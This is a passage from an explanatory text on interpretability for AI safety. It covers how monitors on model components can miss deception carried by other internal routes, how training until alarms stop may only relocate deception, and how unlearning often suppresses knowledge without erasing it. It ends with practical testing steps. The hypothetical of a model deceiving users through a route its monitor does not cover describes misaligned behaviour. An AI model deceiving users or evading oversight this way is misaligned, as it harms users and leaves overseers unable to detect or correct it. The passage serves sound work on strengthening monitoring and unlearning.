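Experiments on truthfulness, arithmetic signs and needless questions are only a partial guide to the behaviors that most worry safety researchers, such as deliberate deception. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list steering and monitoring among the possible uses of interpretability for AI safety, but write that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable for the crucial failures that behavioral tests don't address well.

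### Monitoring needs a place the behavior can't bypass

A monitor doesn't have to read a component that causes the behavior. In the earlier example about plural subjects, head B has no effect on the model's choice of verb, yet a monitor reading it would predict that choice very well. This works only while the two heads stay correlated. A new kind of input could break the correlation without the monitor giving any warning.

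Monitoring a component that does cause the behavior is safer, but the monitor can miss cases where the model produces the behavior through another route. Suppose a model deceives users through route 1 alone in 60% of cases, through route 2 alone in 30%, and through both in 10%. A perfect monitor on route 1 detects 70% of the deception. If engineers then train the model until the alarms stop, they may think they have removed the deception when they have only moved it to route 2.

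A transformer's early layers can affect the output only through the residual stream, so the residual stream vectors for all the tokens at a given layer together contain everything that earlier layers pass on. But a practical monitor reduces these vectors to one or a few numbers, which may discard information the behavior depends on. The behavior may also arise in a later layer. Choosing what to monitor therefore still depends on localizing the behavior.

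If a behavior survives ablation of the monitored component, monitoring that component isn't enough by itself. This is true even if a backup takes over only after the ablation, because later training could lead the model to use the backup routinely.

### Is it enough that an intervention works?

A pragmatic engineer might argue that a change doesn't need to rest on a correct account of the model if it prevents the harm and leaves everything else intact. Barez and colleagues identify this kind of pragmatism as one of six orientations in the field. The argument is convincing for steering, where the goal is to change the model's behavior and engineers can keep measuring that behavior. The results of Lee and colleagues also support it for unlearning, as long as the only concern is what the model outputs immediately afterward.

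The argument fails when the tests cover fewer situations than the model will encounter in use. For example, after Suslik and colleagues removed concepts from a Llama model with one method that edited only MLP blocks, it answered 10.7% of open-ended questions about those concepts correctly, but 43.8% of the same questions in multiple-choice form, where guessing would give 25%. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning in one language had limited effects in others. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered supposedly removed facts more easily than direct questions did.

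A targeted intervention can also fail when someone changes the model later. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that unlearning can create neurons that suppress knowledge without removing it, so the knowledge resurfaces after retraining. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) similarly concludes that ROME and MEMIT suppress a fact's redundant pathways without erasing them.

Even unrelated edits can weaken a removal. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), an edit to a small Qwen model cut the probability of a fact about the Eiffel Tower from about 95% to 0.01% (negative log probability rose from 0.05 to 8.91). After two later edits to other concepts, the probability rose to 0.8% (4.85). That is still far below the original level, but neither later edit was meant to restore the fact.

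These are results too, as a pragmatist can point out, and engineers should run more tests. But they can't test every question or every way someone might later train a model. A localization can help them find missing tests and edits, as when Suslik and colleagues looked beyond the MLP blocks and found knowledge in the embeddings. A wrong localization can instead lead engineers to stop looking, which is why Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability.

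### Practical steps

These results suggest a procedure for engineers who plan to act on a localization:

1. **Test alternatives.** Try equally well-optimized interventions elsewhere. If they work just as well, choose the place with the fewest side effects and don't claim to have found where the behavior happens. This matters especially in regulatory filings, where another competent analyst might name a different location.
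2. **Intervene on the set.** To remove a behavior, disable the main components and then search again for others that can still produce it. Include attention and embeddings as well as MLP blocks. For a monitor, use the same search to find routes it doesn't cover.
3. **Measure side effects at several distances from the target.** Unlearning that the capital of France is Paris also unlearned that the capital of Spain is Madrid 84% as strongly, by a measure based on weight updates in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025). Checking related facts is not enough either. In one comparison in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, four methods changed the target text more than closely related text and so looked well localized, but they also shifted the model's results on general text by 15% to 27%.
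4. **Recheck after every later change.** Repeat the tests after fine-tuning or further edits, using new wordings, formats and languages. For removal, also retrain a copy of the model on some of the removed facts and test it on the others. Where possible, compare its speed of relearning with that of a model that never saw the material.
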